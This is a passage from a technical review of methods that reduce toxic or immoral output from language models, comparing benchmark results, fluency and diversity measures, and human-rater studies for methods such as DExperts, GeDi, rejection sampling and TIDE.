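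A proportional penalty did worse than the ban on both measures. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the classifier, since a proportional penalty also penalizes commands that the classifier rates as only slightly suspicious. Reweighting gives the best trade-off between score and KL divergence in theory, but that result takes the score as given. When small differences in score are mostly error, ignoring them can work better.

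The classifier is the main limit on performance. It reached only 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of moral questions. Replacing its predictions with the true labels cut immorality from 1.90 to 0.13, and completion fell only slightly, to 3.52%.

The pleasantness model did worse than the moral classifier overall but better on the most serious acts. Immorality from acts of degree 3 was 0.040 with the pleasantness model, about a quarter lower than the 0.054 with the moral classifier (the paper's text gives the difference as 34%). Serious acts were so rare for every player that this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a pleasantness score would be adequate for blocking the worst conduct, and the moral classifier would be useful for blocking petty theft and lying.

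### Building the moral score into the list of commands

A ban removes commands after GPT-2 has proposed them. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead trained the proposing model to suggest fewer harmful commands. The moral judgments for their player, GALAD, come from Delphi, which at 11 billion parameters is too slow to run at every move, so they used it only during training.

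The training data consisted of recorded games, with each command paired with the descriptions before it. The researchers removed the 25 test games from this data. Delphi estimated the probability that each command was bad in its situation, and the loss on that command shrank accordingly:

$$L=\lambda\,\big(1-P(\text{bad}\mid c,a)\big)\,\big(-\log q(a\mid c)\big)$$

where $q$ is the proposing model and $\lambda$ is a constant. If $p(a\mid c)$ is how often players typed a command in that situation, the model that minimises this loss is

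$$q(a\mid c)\propto p(a\mid c)\,\big(1-P(\text{bad}\mid c,a)\big)$$

GALAD uses the same multiplier from Bayes' rule as FUDGE, but learns it once in advance instead of applying it during generation. Suppose half the players attacked a troll and half gave it lunch, and Delphi rates the attack 90% likely to be bad and the lunch 10%. The trained model would propose the attack 10% of the time and the lunch 90%.

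However, the model can still propose a command that has a low probability. If it drew 30 proposals, a command with a 10% chance per draw would appear at least once 96% of the time, unless nucleus sampling had already removed it. The player then chooses the command with the best expected game score, and the game may well reward the attack.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with strong earlier methods for restraining players, and that task performance improved by 4%. The performance result comes from the same difficult games, though, so it has the same weakness as the earlier experiment's evidence on whether the moral score reduces performance.

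Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the benchmark's moral labels. They showed crowdworkers 210 marked moments from the games, each with the 15 preceding turns, and collected five judgements per moment. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. Pairs of workers gave the same good-or-bad judgement 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30.

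Some of this disagreement comes from the labelling method. The crowdworkers saw the context, but the students marked acts in the source code without considering how the player had got there, so breaking into a house always counts as bad. Because the seriousness ratings were the least reliable part, Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted acts only as good or bad in their main results. Including seriousness didn't change any of the trends they report.

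## Benchmark experiments with toxicity scores

Researchers have tested toxicity scores on generated text far more often than moral scores, and since 2021 most have also measured fluency. Toxicity fell in nearly every experiment, often by more than half, and perplexity usually rose. How much each changed depends on the prompts, the number of continuations per prompt and the temperature, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

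### The 2020 comparison on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, with the smallest GPT-2 as the base model. Three of their methods do not change GPT-2's weights: the word list, PPLM, and vocabulary shifting, their name for adjusting each token's logit by a fixed amount. The other two train GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. One uses only non-toxic documents, while the other starts each document with a code word for toxic or non-toxic, then puts the non-toxic code word before every prompt.

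| Method | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no filter | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Code word | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Word list | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further pre-training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM (ten continuations per prompt) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

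With the word list, toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.81, compared with 0.88 without a filter. Vocabulary shifting did about as well. A list of swear words won't stop a sentence such as "People like you are too stupid to vote", which contains no profanity. And when the list blocks one insult, the model can generate another that isn't on it.

Further pre-training on non-toxic documents did much better, at 0.59, and it doesn't slow GPT-2's text generation. When Gehman and colleagues ran the same training on toxic documents, toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77. A fairly small amount of text can therefore change the model's toxicity substantially in either direction.

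PPLM has the lowest figures in the table, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone. Generating 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts would have taken one processor more than a year, so Gehman and colleagues generated only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, on 10,000 prompts. Reversing the calculation used for the moral-direction filter gives PPLM a toxicity probability over 25 continuations of between 0.49 and 0.81 on toxic prompts and between 0.17 and 0.37 on non-toxic ones. The figures for further pre-training, 0.59 and 0.23, fall within these ranges, so the experiment can't show which method works better.

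Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model in the study, including the detoxified ones, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. They also report that the detoxified models still had reasonable perplexity on human-written text.

### DExperts and GeDi

A year later, Liu and colleagues reported toxicity, fluency and diversity together. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, they generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM). They computed the continuations' perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

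| Method | TP | EMT | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no filter | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 40.61 |
| Further pre-training | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 60.03 |
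| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.41 |

With large experts, DExperts cut toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128. Perplexity rose by 27%, from 25.45 to 32.41, and distinct-2 barely changed. Further pre-training had almost the same perplexity as DExperts but nearly three times the toxicity probability. GeDi reduced toxicity probability to 0.217, but its perplexity was 60.03, more than double that of the base model.

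The table suggests that the ratio between expert and anti-expert matters more than the non-toxic expert. On its own, the non-toxic expert lowered toxicity probability only to 0.464. Its perplexity was high, probably because Liu and colleagues had trained it on online comments and its output resembled them. They trained the anti-expert on comments too, so the ratio cancels much of the shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity.

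The experts need little training data. Large experts trained on only about 650 comments, for three minutes on one graphics processor, reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The method also doesn't need the base model's weights. Liu and colleagues applied it to Ada, a version of GPT-3 whose interface returned only the 100 most probable next tokens, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Most of the added computation comes from running two extra models at every token, which roughly triples the total when the experts are as large as the base model.

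### Reading perplexity and distinct-n

The perplexity column is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues averaged the perplexities of individual continuations, and a few very strange texts can dominate such an average. If 95 out of 100 continuations have a perplexity of 25 and the other five are gibberish at 725, the average is 60, the same as GeDi's. The average could also be 60 if every continuation were slightly odd, though readers would probably find these two cases very different.

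Perplexity can also rise without any loss of quality. Suppose 90% of the continuations of a prompt are toxic, and a perfect filter removes them. The remaining texts had only 10% of the probability. If they are as varied as the original mixture, their average negative log-probability under the base model is higher by $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Spread over 20 tokens, that raises perplexity by about 12%, even though the base model could have written each of these texts. On non-toxic prompts, where only a few continuations in 100 are toxic, the same calculation gives an increase of less than 1%. The 27% rise with DExperts must therefore have another cause, most likely the many small changes it makes to harmless text.

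Low perplexity can also be a bad sign, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list a perplexity of 25.57 and a distinct-2 (a measure of diversity) of 0.87 for unfiltered GPT-2 Large. They list 12.97 and 0.78 for FUDGE, and 21.59 and 0.76 for a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. Both methods look more fluent than the base model, but the researchers suspect from the lower diversity that the methods fell back on a narrow range of safe continuations.

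Distinct-n exposed the problem there, but it has its own weaknesses, including a dependence on length. A text of $L$ words contains at most $L-2$ three-word sequences, so distinct-3 can't exceed 0.9 for 20 words or 0.6 for five. This may explain why, in the DExperts table, distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73 with the anti-expert alone while distinct-1 stayed at 0.58. Repetition would normally lower distinct-1 too, whereas very short continuations would lower only distinct-3. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to a weaker contrast between the two models, and both explanations could be true.

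A more serious weakness is that distinct-n counts different words but ignores what they are about. "The gay couple next door adopted a puppy" and "The nice couple next door adopted a puppy" each have eight words and seven different two-word sequences, so both get a distinct-2 of 0.875. A filter that replaced "gay" in every text would leave the measure almost unchanged. The worry is realistic because Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at producing text about marginalised groups.

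The averaging also hides losses of diversity across prompts. Liu and colleagues computed distinct-n among the 25 continuations of each prompt and then averaged over prompts. A model that answered all 10,000 prompts with the same 25 varied sentences would score well, since the measure never compares continuations of different prompts.

### Drawing again until a text passes

Welbl and colleagues tested rejection sampling on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4, a collection of web pages that excludes documents containing certain offensive words. Only 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's training data. The cleaner data helped when the model wrote without a prompt (a toxicity probability of 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2) but made almost no difference after toxic prompts (0.87 and 0.88).

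Their filter checks up to four continuations and returns the first that passes a strict threshold, or the least toxic if none passes. Its scores come from a BERT model they trained on a public dataset, while Perspective graded the results. Both classifiers learned from online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, so they may make some of the same errors.

Welbl and colleagues combined this filter with PPLM and with a third approach, which trains a new model after removing every document with a toxicity score above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.

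| Method | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training data | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Rejection filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM and rejection filter | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Strictest data and rejection filter | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
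| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The rejection filter alone reduced toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic ones. It outperformed training on the most strictly filtered data, which required training a new model for about five days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. The filter requires no change to the model, but the model must generate up to four times as much text, and BERT must run on each continuation.

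Even with filtering, toxic prompts produced far more toxic text than a perfect classifier and four independent draws would suggest. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the unfiltered 0.87 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 7.8% of single continuations were toxic. All four draws would then be toxic about four times in 100,000. The filtered probability of 0.31 corresponds to 1.5% of single continuations. Most of the difference must come from classifier errors and from prompts with mostly toxic continuations.

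This comparison doesn't include the perplexity or diversity of the filtered text. The base model wrote every continuation in full, so the filter can't cause the awkward wording that comes from blocking a word mid-sentence. The filter can still change which subjects appear. Welbl and colleagues report that reducing toxicity scores made their models worse at predicting held-out text, especially text by and about marginalised groups.

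They also question the benchmark. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge a text, so they repeated the test with longer continuations, cut off any unfinished last sentence, and got similar results. They doubt that reducing toxicity probability below 0.01 means much with such an imperfect grader, so they asked human raters.

PPLM's results varied widely between the three studies. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, it had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts over ten continuations. Unfiltered GPT-2 must have scored between 0.23 and 0.48 over the same number, so PPLM did help. For Welbl and colleagues, it reduced toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.25. For Liu and colleagues, it barely changed toxicity probability (0.520 to 0.518) but raised perplexity by 28%. The base models differed, and both later groups had to adapt PPLM to theirs. Its step size and other settings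 have no fixed relation to the amount of detoxification, so a single poor result may reflect the settings more than the method.

### Lookahead decoding

Lookahead decoding sums over possible endings under a simplified model of the text. It worked well on GPT-2 Large even though its scorer was crude. Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared a plain hidden Markov model with their own context-aware version.

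| Method | EMT | Probable TP | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no filter | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| Plain hidden Markov model | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| Context-aware version | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

Perplexity rose by 17% and diversity fell slightly. Nearly all the improvement in detoxification came from looking ahead. The context-aware version predicts the base model's next word much better than the plain version, with a perplexity 60% lower, but it was only slightly better at detoxification. The scorer's weights came from Perspective-rated texts in the same benchmark, which probably makes the method better suited to this test.

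The paper calls the second column average toxicity in some places and maximum toxicity in others. It is probably toxicity probability, because the paper's rows for GeDi and PPLM, including perplexity, exactly match the 2021 results of Liu and colleagues, where the same numbers are toxicity probabilities.

The copied rows aren't comparable with the rest of the table because the unfiltered baseline differs between studies. GPT-2 Large without a filter scored 0.520 in the 2021 study but 0.254 in this table, perhaps because the prompts or Perspective itself had changed, and nobody rescored the older methods to match. As a result, GeDi, at 0.217, looks barely better than no filter, and PPLM, at 0.518, looks twice as toxic.

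Lookahead adds 14% to decoding time, which is also small compared with other methods. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long to run as the base model, and that PPLM takes 40 times as long.

Lookahead was also tested on a newer model, Alibaba's two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which writes captions for images. On a collection of hateful memes, it reduced the maximum toxicity of the captions from 0.249 to 0.188. A prompt asking the model to avoid offensive language is far simpler to set up and reduced it to 0.224. Lookahead raised perplexity by half, from 2.36 to 3.56, but slightly improved distinct-2, from 0.45 to 0.48. The reduction in toxicity is much smaller than on GPT-2, but captioning images with an instruction-trained model is a very different test.

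### Older methods rescored in 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias avoided the problem of copied figures by rerunning every method and scoring all the texts with the same version of Perspective. The figures below are for GPT-2 Large on the benchmark's challenging prompts, again with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1.

Their comparison includes three methods not yet described here. DeStein and Toxification Reversal push the model's internal representations away from a direction associated with toxic text. SASA, published by Ko and colleagues in 2025, finds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own representations and adjusts each token's probability according to which side the token leads to. RAD is reward-augmented decoding, and $\beta$ is its strength. TIDE is Saglam and Kalogerias's own method.

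| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no filter | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, $\beta=100$ | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, $\beta=50$ | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, $\beta=75$ | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| RAD, $\beta=100$ | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
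| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

Among the older methods, GeDi reduces toxicity far more than DExperts here, although DExperts clearly beat it in 2021. The prompts may explain the change, because GeDi steers hardest when the text so far looks toxic, as it does after many of these prompts, while DExperts applies the same correction everywhere. The low temperature could also explain it.

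Temperature matters for SASA, which had almost no effect at any strength that Saglam and Kalogerias tried. A temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two tokens to the tenth power, so odds of 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1. A program that adjusts the probabilities after that step must change the odds by a factor of more than 1,024 to make the second token the more likely one. With an exponential adjustment at $\beta=50$, that takes a difference in reward of about 0.14. Saglam and Kalogerias report that SASA's adjustments were too small to move much probability once the distribution was so peaked. SASA's original paper reports larger gains.

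Reward-augmented decoding shows the trade-off between toxicity and fluency most clearly. Doubling $\beta$ from 50 to 100 reduced toxicity probability from 0.120 to 0.046 and raised perplexity from 5.50 to 7.21. The study did not measure diversity, so it can't show whether any of these methods improved its scores by repeating safe phrases.

### Detoxifying without training

TIDE changes the model's input and leaves its weights and decoding rule unchanged. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. TIDE shifts these numbers slightly until the model writes a continuation that the toxicity classifier accepts.

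Let $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from them. The useful direction would be the gradient of $\Phi$, which gives the direction of steepest increase, but Perspective returns only a score and no gradient. TIDE therefore estimates the gradient by trial. It adds small random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, has the model write a continuation from each noisy version, and scores them all:

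$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $\mu$ sets the size of the noise and $N$ is the number of trials. Noise that raised the toxicity score shifts $g$ towards it, and noise that lowered the score shifts $g$ away. The program then takes a fixed-length step opposite to $g$.

Suppose there are only two numbers to change, the current score is 0.8, and $\mu=0.1$. Raising the first number by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.6, and raising the second by 0.1 increases it to 0.9. The two terms are $(-2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so their average is $g=(-1,0.5)$. The program moves in the direction opposite to $g$, increasing the first number and decreasing the second by half as much.

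After each step, the model generates a new continuation. TIDE stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten steps. It limits the angle between the new and original embeddings to keep the input from drifting into regions not covered in the model's training. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into words, they got the original prompt every time, so the changes are too small to correspond to different words.

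TIDE's gradient estimate must be very rough. A 12-token prompt in GPT-2 Large is represented by $12\times1{,}280=15{,}360$ numbers, and TIDE tries eight random directions. For a smooth function of $d$ numbers, the cosine between an estimate from $N$ random directions and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{N/d}$, which here is 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles. Saglam and Kalogerias note that small values of $N$ work surprisingly well and suggest that an exact direction isn't necessary. It may also be that many small changes to the input lead to a less toxic continuation, and that most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the stopping rule. Running the same procedure with purely random steps would help distinguish these explanations.

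TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 means that about four of the 1,199 prompts still produced a toxic continuation. This figure makes TIDE look better than it is, because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective scores its text below 0.5, and the test then counts the texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. The other methods don't use Perspective during generation. To check for this bias, Saglam and Kalogerias graded the texts with Detoxify instead and found that TIDE was still less toxic at similar perplexity. By Perspective's scores, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was 0.156, compared with 0.209 for reward-augmented decoding at almost the same perplexity.

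TIDE needs a lot of computation. It took 3.17 steps on average, and it generates and scores nine continuations at each step, or about 29 for every text it returns. That took up to nine seconds, compared with about one for reward-augmented decoding. Rejection sampling with Perspective as the scorer could use the same 29 attempts, but the study doesn't include it. It would probably do badly at a temperature of 0.1, because the model writes almost the same text each time, but it would be the obvious alternative to TIDE at a temperature of 1. Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE eliminated toxic continuations at that temperature when it averaged over several continuations per trial, which takes more computation.

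They also tested TIDE on Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They could compare it only with reward-augmented decoding and SASA, because the older methods depend on components built for GPT-2. They report that TIDE generally gave the best combination of toxicity and perplexity on these models too. TIDE needs access to the input embeddings, so it can't be used with services that accept only text. However, it isn't tied to one classifier, so it can still be used if Perspective becomes unavailable.

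### Methods without an outside score

A filter depends on its scorer, and some recent methods try to work without one. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers of a single model, each of which can produce its own prediction of the next token. It finds layers whose predictions seem to carry toxic or false content and lowers the probability of tokens that those layers favour more than the final layer does.

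Dong and colleagues tested their method mainly on chat models with seven billion parameters, using requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, so the results can't be compared with those on RealToxicityPrompts. According to a classifier, the average share of safe answers rose from 58% to 66% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 43% to 51% for Mistral 7B. Fluency on this test, by their own measure, fell for all four models, including from 7.33 to 6.87 for Llama and from 7.22 to 6.03 for Mistral, although they present the method as preserving it. They report about 2% extra running time, but their individual timings range from 14% faster to 16% slower than the unfiltered model, perhaps because the answers differed in length.

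Editing a model's internal activations leads to the same trade-off. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced Llama 3 8B's average Detoxify toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.183 with no change in perplexity. On another dataset, their strongest setting reduced toxicity to 0.011 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 29.9.

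## What human raters find

Most of the benchmark experiments used Perspective to score text, so their results depend on how well its scores match readers' judgements. In a small check by Gehman and colleagues, three readers agreed with Perspective on 80% of GPT-2's texts, compared with 88% of web documents. With 100 texts of each kind, that gap could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in correlation from 0.83 to 0.65. All the machine-written texts came from ordinary GPT-2, so agreement may differ after filtering, which changes the mix of texts that Perspective scores. Two larger studies from 2021 asked people to rate detoxified text.

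### Comparing two continuations

Liu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare DExperts with four baselines: unfiltered GPT-2 Large, PPLM, GeDi and further pre-training. They chose 120 non-toxic prompts at random and drew two pairs of continuations per prompt for each baseline, giving 240 pairs per baseline and 960 in all. Three workers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt, and they could rate the two as equal.

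In each comparison, the workers picked DExperts as less toxic more often than they picked its rival. Against GPT-2 the difference was 10%, probably meaning percentage points, and they rated the two equally fluent. Perspective's scores had shown a much larger difference, with a toxicity probability of 0.520 for GPT-2 and 0.128 for DExperts.

These numbers measure different things. Toxicity probability counts the prompts with at least one toxic text among 25, while the workers saw only one text from each model at a time. Suppose a single continuation is toxic with probability $q_G$ for GPT-2 and $q_D$ for DExperts, and that workers see a difference only when exactly one of the two is toxic. DExperts then wins more often than it loses by

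$$q_G(1-q_D)-q_D(1-q_G)=q_G-q_D$$

If every prompt carried the same risk, the two toxicity probabilities would mean that 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations and 0.5% of DExperts' were toxic. Perfect raters would then prefer DExperts by a little over two points, but the workers preferred it by ten. Uneven risk across prompts would make the expected gap larger. Workers may also have picked the milder of two texts that both scored below 0.5. The result is also imprecise, since the margin of error on 240 pairs would be about eight points if workers preferred DExperts in 25% of pairs and GPT-2 in 15%.

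The fluency ratings were equal even though perplexity had risen by 27%. Workers using the same kind of form did notice worse writing in an experiment on steering text towards negative sentiment, where they rated GeDi's continuations of positive prompts much less fluent and relevant than those of DExperts. GeDi's perplexity was 84, compared with 46 for DExperts. Readers apparently noticed this near doubling of perplexity but not the 27% rise.

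### Rating one text at a time

Welbl and colleagues ran the more thorough study. They prepared 300 texts from each of eight models (their standard model and seven detoxified versions). Forty-nine contractors with about an hour's training rated the texts, with at least three people rating each one. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and stopped at the end of a sentence. The length probably helped, because Perspective and the raters agreed poorly on continuations under 50 words long that followed toxic prompts.

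Raters saw the prompt and the continuation in different colours and judged only what the continuation added. The instructions give "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses" as a toxic example, although the words "in nice houses" are harmless on their own. If the sentence ends "in squalor", the continuation isn't toxic. The raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". Welbl and colleagues counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and discarded the "not sure" answers, which were about 1% of all answers.

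A random sample from a detoxified model would contain hardly any high-scoring texts. The researchers therefore took 35% of the texts from each of the two lowest quarters of Perspective's scale and 15% from each of the two highest, then weighted the ratings to undo this. The weighted average amounts to

$$\bar h=\sum_b \pi_b\,\bar h_b$$

where $\pi_b$ is the share of the model's output in score band $b$ and $\bar h_b$ is the average human rating there. Most of the weight falls on the lowest band. If 95% of a model's output lies in that band, the 105 texts rated there decide 95% of the average, and one text that every rater calls toxic raises it by almost a percentage point.

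The methods that lowered Perspective's toxicity scores also lowered average human ratings of toxicity, and ranking the models by either measure gives nearly the same order. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average human rating was about 0.10 for the standard model and about 0.03 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

The raters agreed less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the standard model's texts and 0.48 over all models, about the same as in earlier studies of abusive language. Much of the disagreement came from questions that the instructions left open, such as whether a neutral report of a crime, a quoted insult or rudeness about Nazis is toxic. One text reported that people more than 1.5 km away had heard a motorbike strike and kill a man. Three raters called it not toxic, two called it toxic and two weren't sure. A classifier can't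 closely match human judgement on texts like that, because the raters themselves disagree.

The same raters judged whether each text was comprehensible, consistent with the prompt in topic and style, and grammatical. The best possible score is 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human toxicity ratings.

| Method | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical | Correlation with Perspective |
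|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Strictest training data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Rejection filter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Strictest data and rejection filter | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The raters saw almost no loss of quality. The largest change from the standard model is PPLM's four-point gain in consistency, possibly because Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive texts before the rating.

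These questions could miss a lot, though, because scores of 0.97 and 0.98 are so near the maximum that only gross failures would show up. The model trained on the strictest data was much worse than the standard model at predicting a word from a long passage (34.9% accuracy, compared with 50.1%), but raters who read one short text at a time hardly noticed the difference.

### Why more of the remaining high scores are wrong

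Welbl and colleagues looked separately at continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75. Human raters found these texts less toxic from the detoxified models than from the standard model, and least toxic where the detoxification was strongest. After strong detoxification, the raters found that most of the texts Perspective scored as probably toxic were not toxic.

This can happen without any change in the classifier. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are really toxic, $t$ the chance that the classifier gives a toxic text a high score, and $f$ the chance that it gives a harmless one a high score. The share of high scores that are false positives is

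$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi t}$$

Suppose that 300 of a model's 10,000 continuations are toxic, and that a classifier gives high scores to 50% of toxic texts ($t$) and 0.1% of harmless ones ($f$). It then gives high scores to 150 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so about 6% of the high scores are wrong. If a filter reduces the number of toxic texts to 10, the classifier gives high scores to five toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so about 67% of the high scores are wrong. The share of errors rises because there are far fewer true positives and about as many false positives as before.

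The rejection filter adds to this effect. It returns texts that its own BERT classifier rates as clean, so if Perspective still gives one of them a high score, that score may well be wrong.

Some of the errors are crude. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring texts from the model that combines the most strictly filtered training data with the rejection filter. One describes a beer with "a hint of spiciness" (0.90), and another advertises double-bass lessons that cover "spiccato", a bowing technique (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word that starts with the same four letters, which spell an ethnic slur. The classifier may be reacting to parts of words.

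Words for minority groups were another source of false positives. Among continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5, the word "gay" appears in 4.1% of those from the standard model and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 high-scoring texts containing the word and judged 32% harmless, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

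Perspective also became less useful for ranking high-scoring texts. For toxic prompts, its correlation with human ratings in the top quarter of the scale fell from 0.65 for the standard model to 0.13 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For non-toxic prompts, it fell from -0.11 to -0.33. These figures are rough, because each model had only about 45 texts in that range, and perhaps a quarter of them followed toxic prompts. The model that combined all three methods had just three texts there, so the overall correlation of 0.49 for that model is almost no evidence of how well Perspective ranks high-scoring texts.

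False positives also keep the benchmark score above zero. In the example, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 2.5%, since each of 25 harmless texts has a 0.1% chance of a high score. The rejection filter cut the measured figure from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts, so it must have removed a lot of real abuse. But a cut from 0.05 to 0.01 might come largely from removing harmless texts that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

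### Newer ratings, and moral scores

The human ratings from 2025 and 2026 cover related methods, not filtering itself. Wang and colleagues, who edit a model's internal activations, had two people rate 60 texts from Llama 3 8B with and without the edit. The raters didn't know which method had produced each text. The share they called toxic fell from 0.240 to 0.184, and fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The drop in toxicity amounts to only three or four texts in 60, which could easily be due to chance. The toxicity figures are also odd because neither is a multiple of 1/120, as the average of two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 texts must be.

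A much larger collection of ratings covers programs that rewrite toxic sentences politely. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used native speakers' ratings of about 16,600 pairs of original and rewritten text, from 20 such systems in nine languages, to test which automatic measures agree with people. The usual fluency score, which counts the character sequences that a rewrite shares with a human-written version, had almost no correlation with people's fluency ratings in English, German, Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. Newer neural-network measures did better, but their correlations ranged from weak to moderate. The fluency comparison didn't include perplexity, and rewriting is harder than filtering because the program must preserve the toxic sentence's meaning.

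There is less evidence from human raters for moral scores. Schramowski and colleagues surveyed people about questions such as "Should I steal money?" but report no human ratings of the text produced with their moral-direction filter. The closest test is the Georgia Tech experiment, in which crowdworkers labelled GPT-2's output, but it used the moral classifier to guide the model's training, not to filter its output. The toxicity questions in the 2021 studies wouldn't suit a moral filter, because a politely told story about a theft is "not toxic" under their instructions. Raters would have to judge both the conduct in the story and whether removing it made the story worse.

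### Language models as raters

Reading abuse is unpleasant work. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, 62% reported at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. Language models are a cheap substitute for human raters, and researchers now use them widely to judge text. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on language generation, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a model as judge validated it against people.

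To make that comparison for toxicity, they had a language model write sentences of varying toxicity and had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. Ten language models then rated the same sentences, using three levels of detail in the instructions and four rating scales. The models' average ratings differed from people's by 0.16 points on average, while Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points lower than people did and Detoxify 1.03 points lower.

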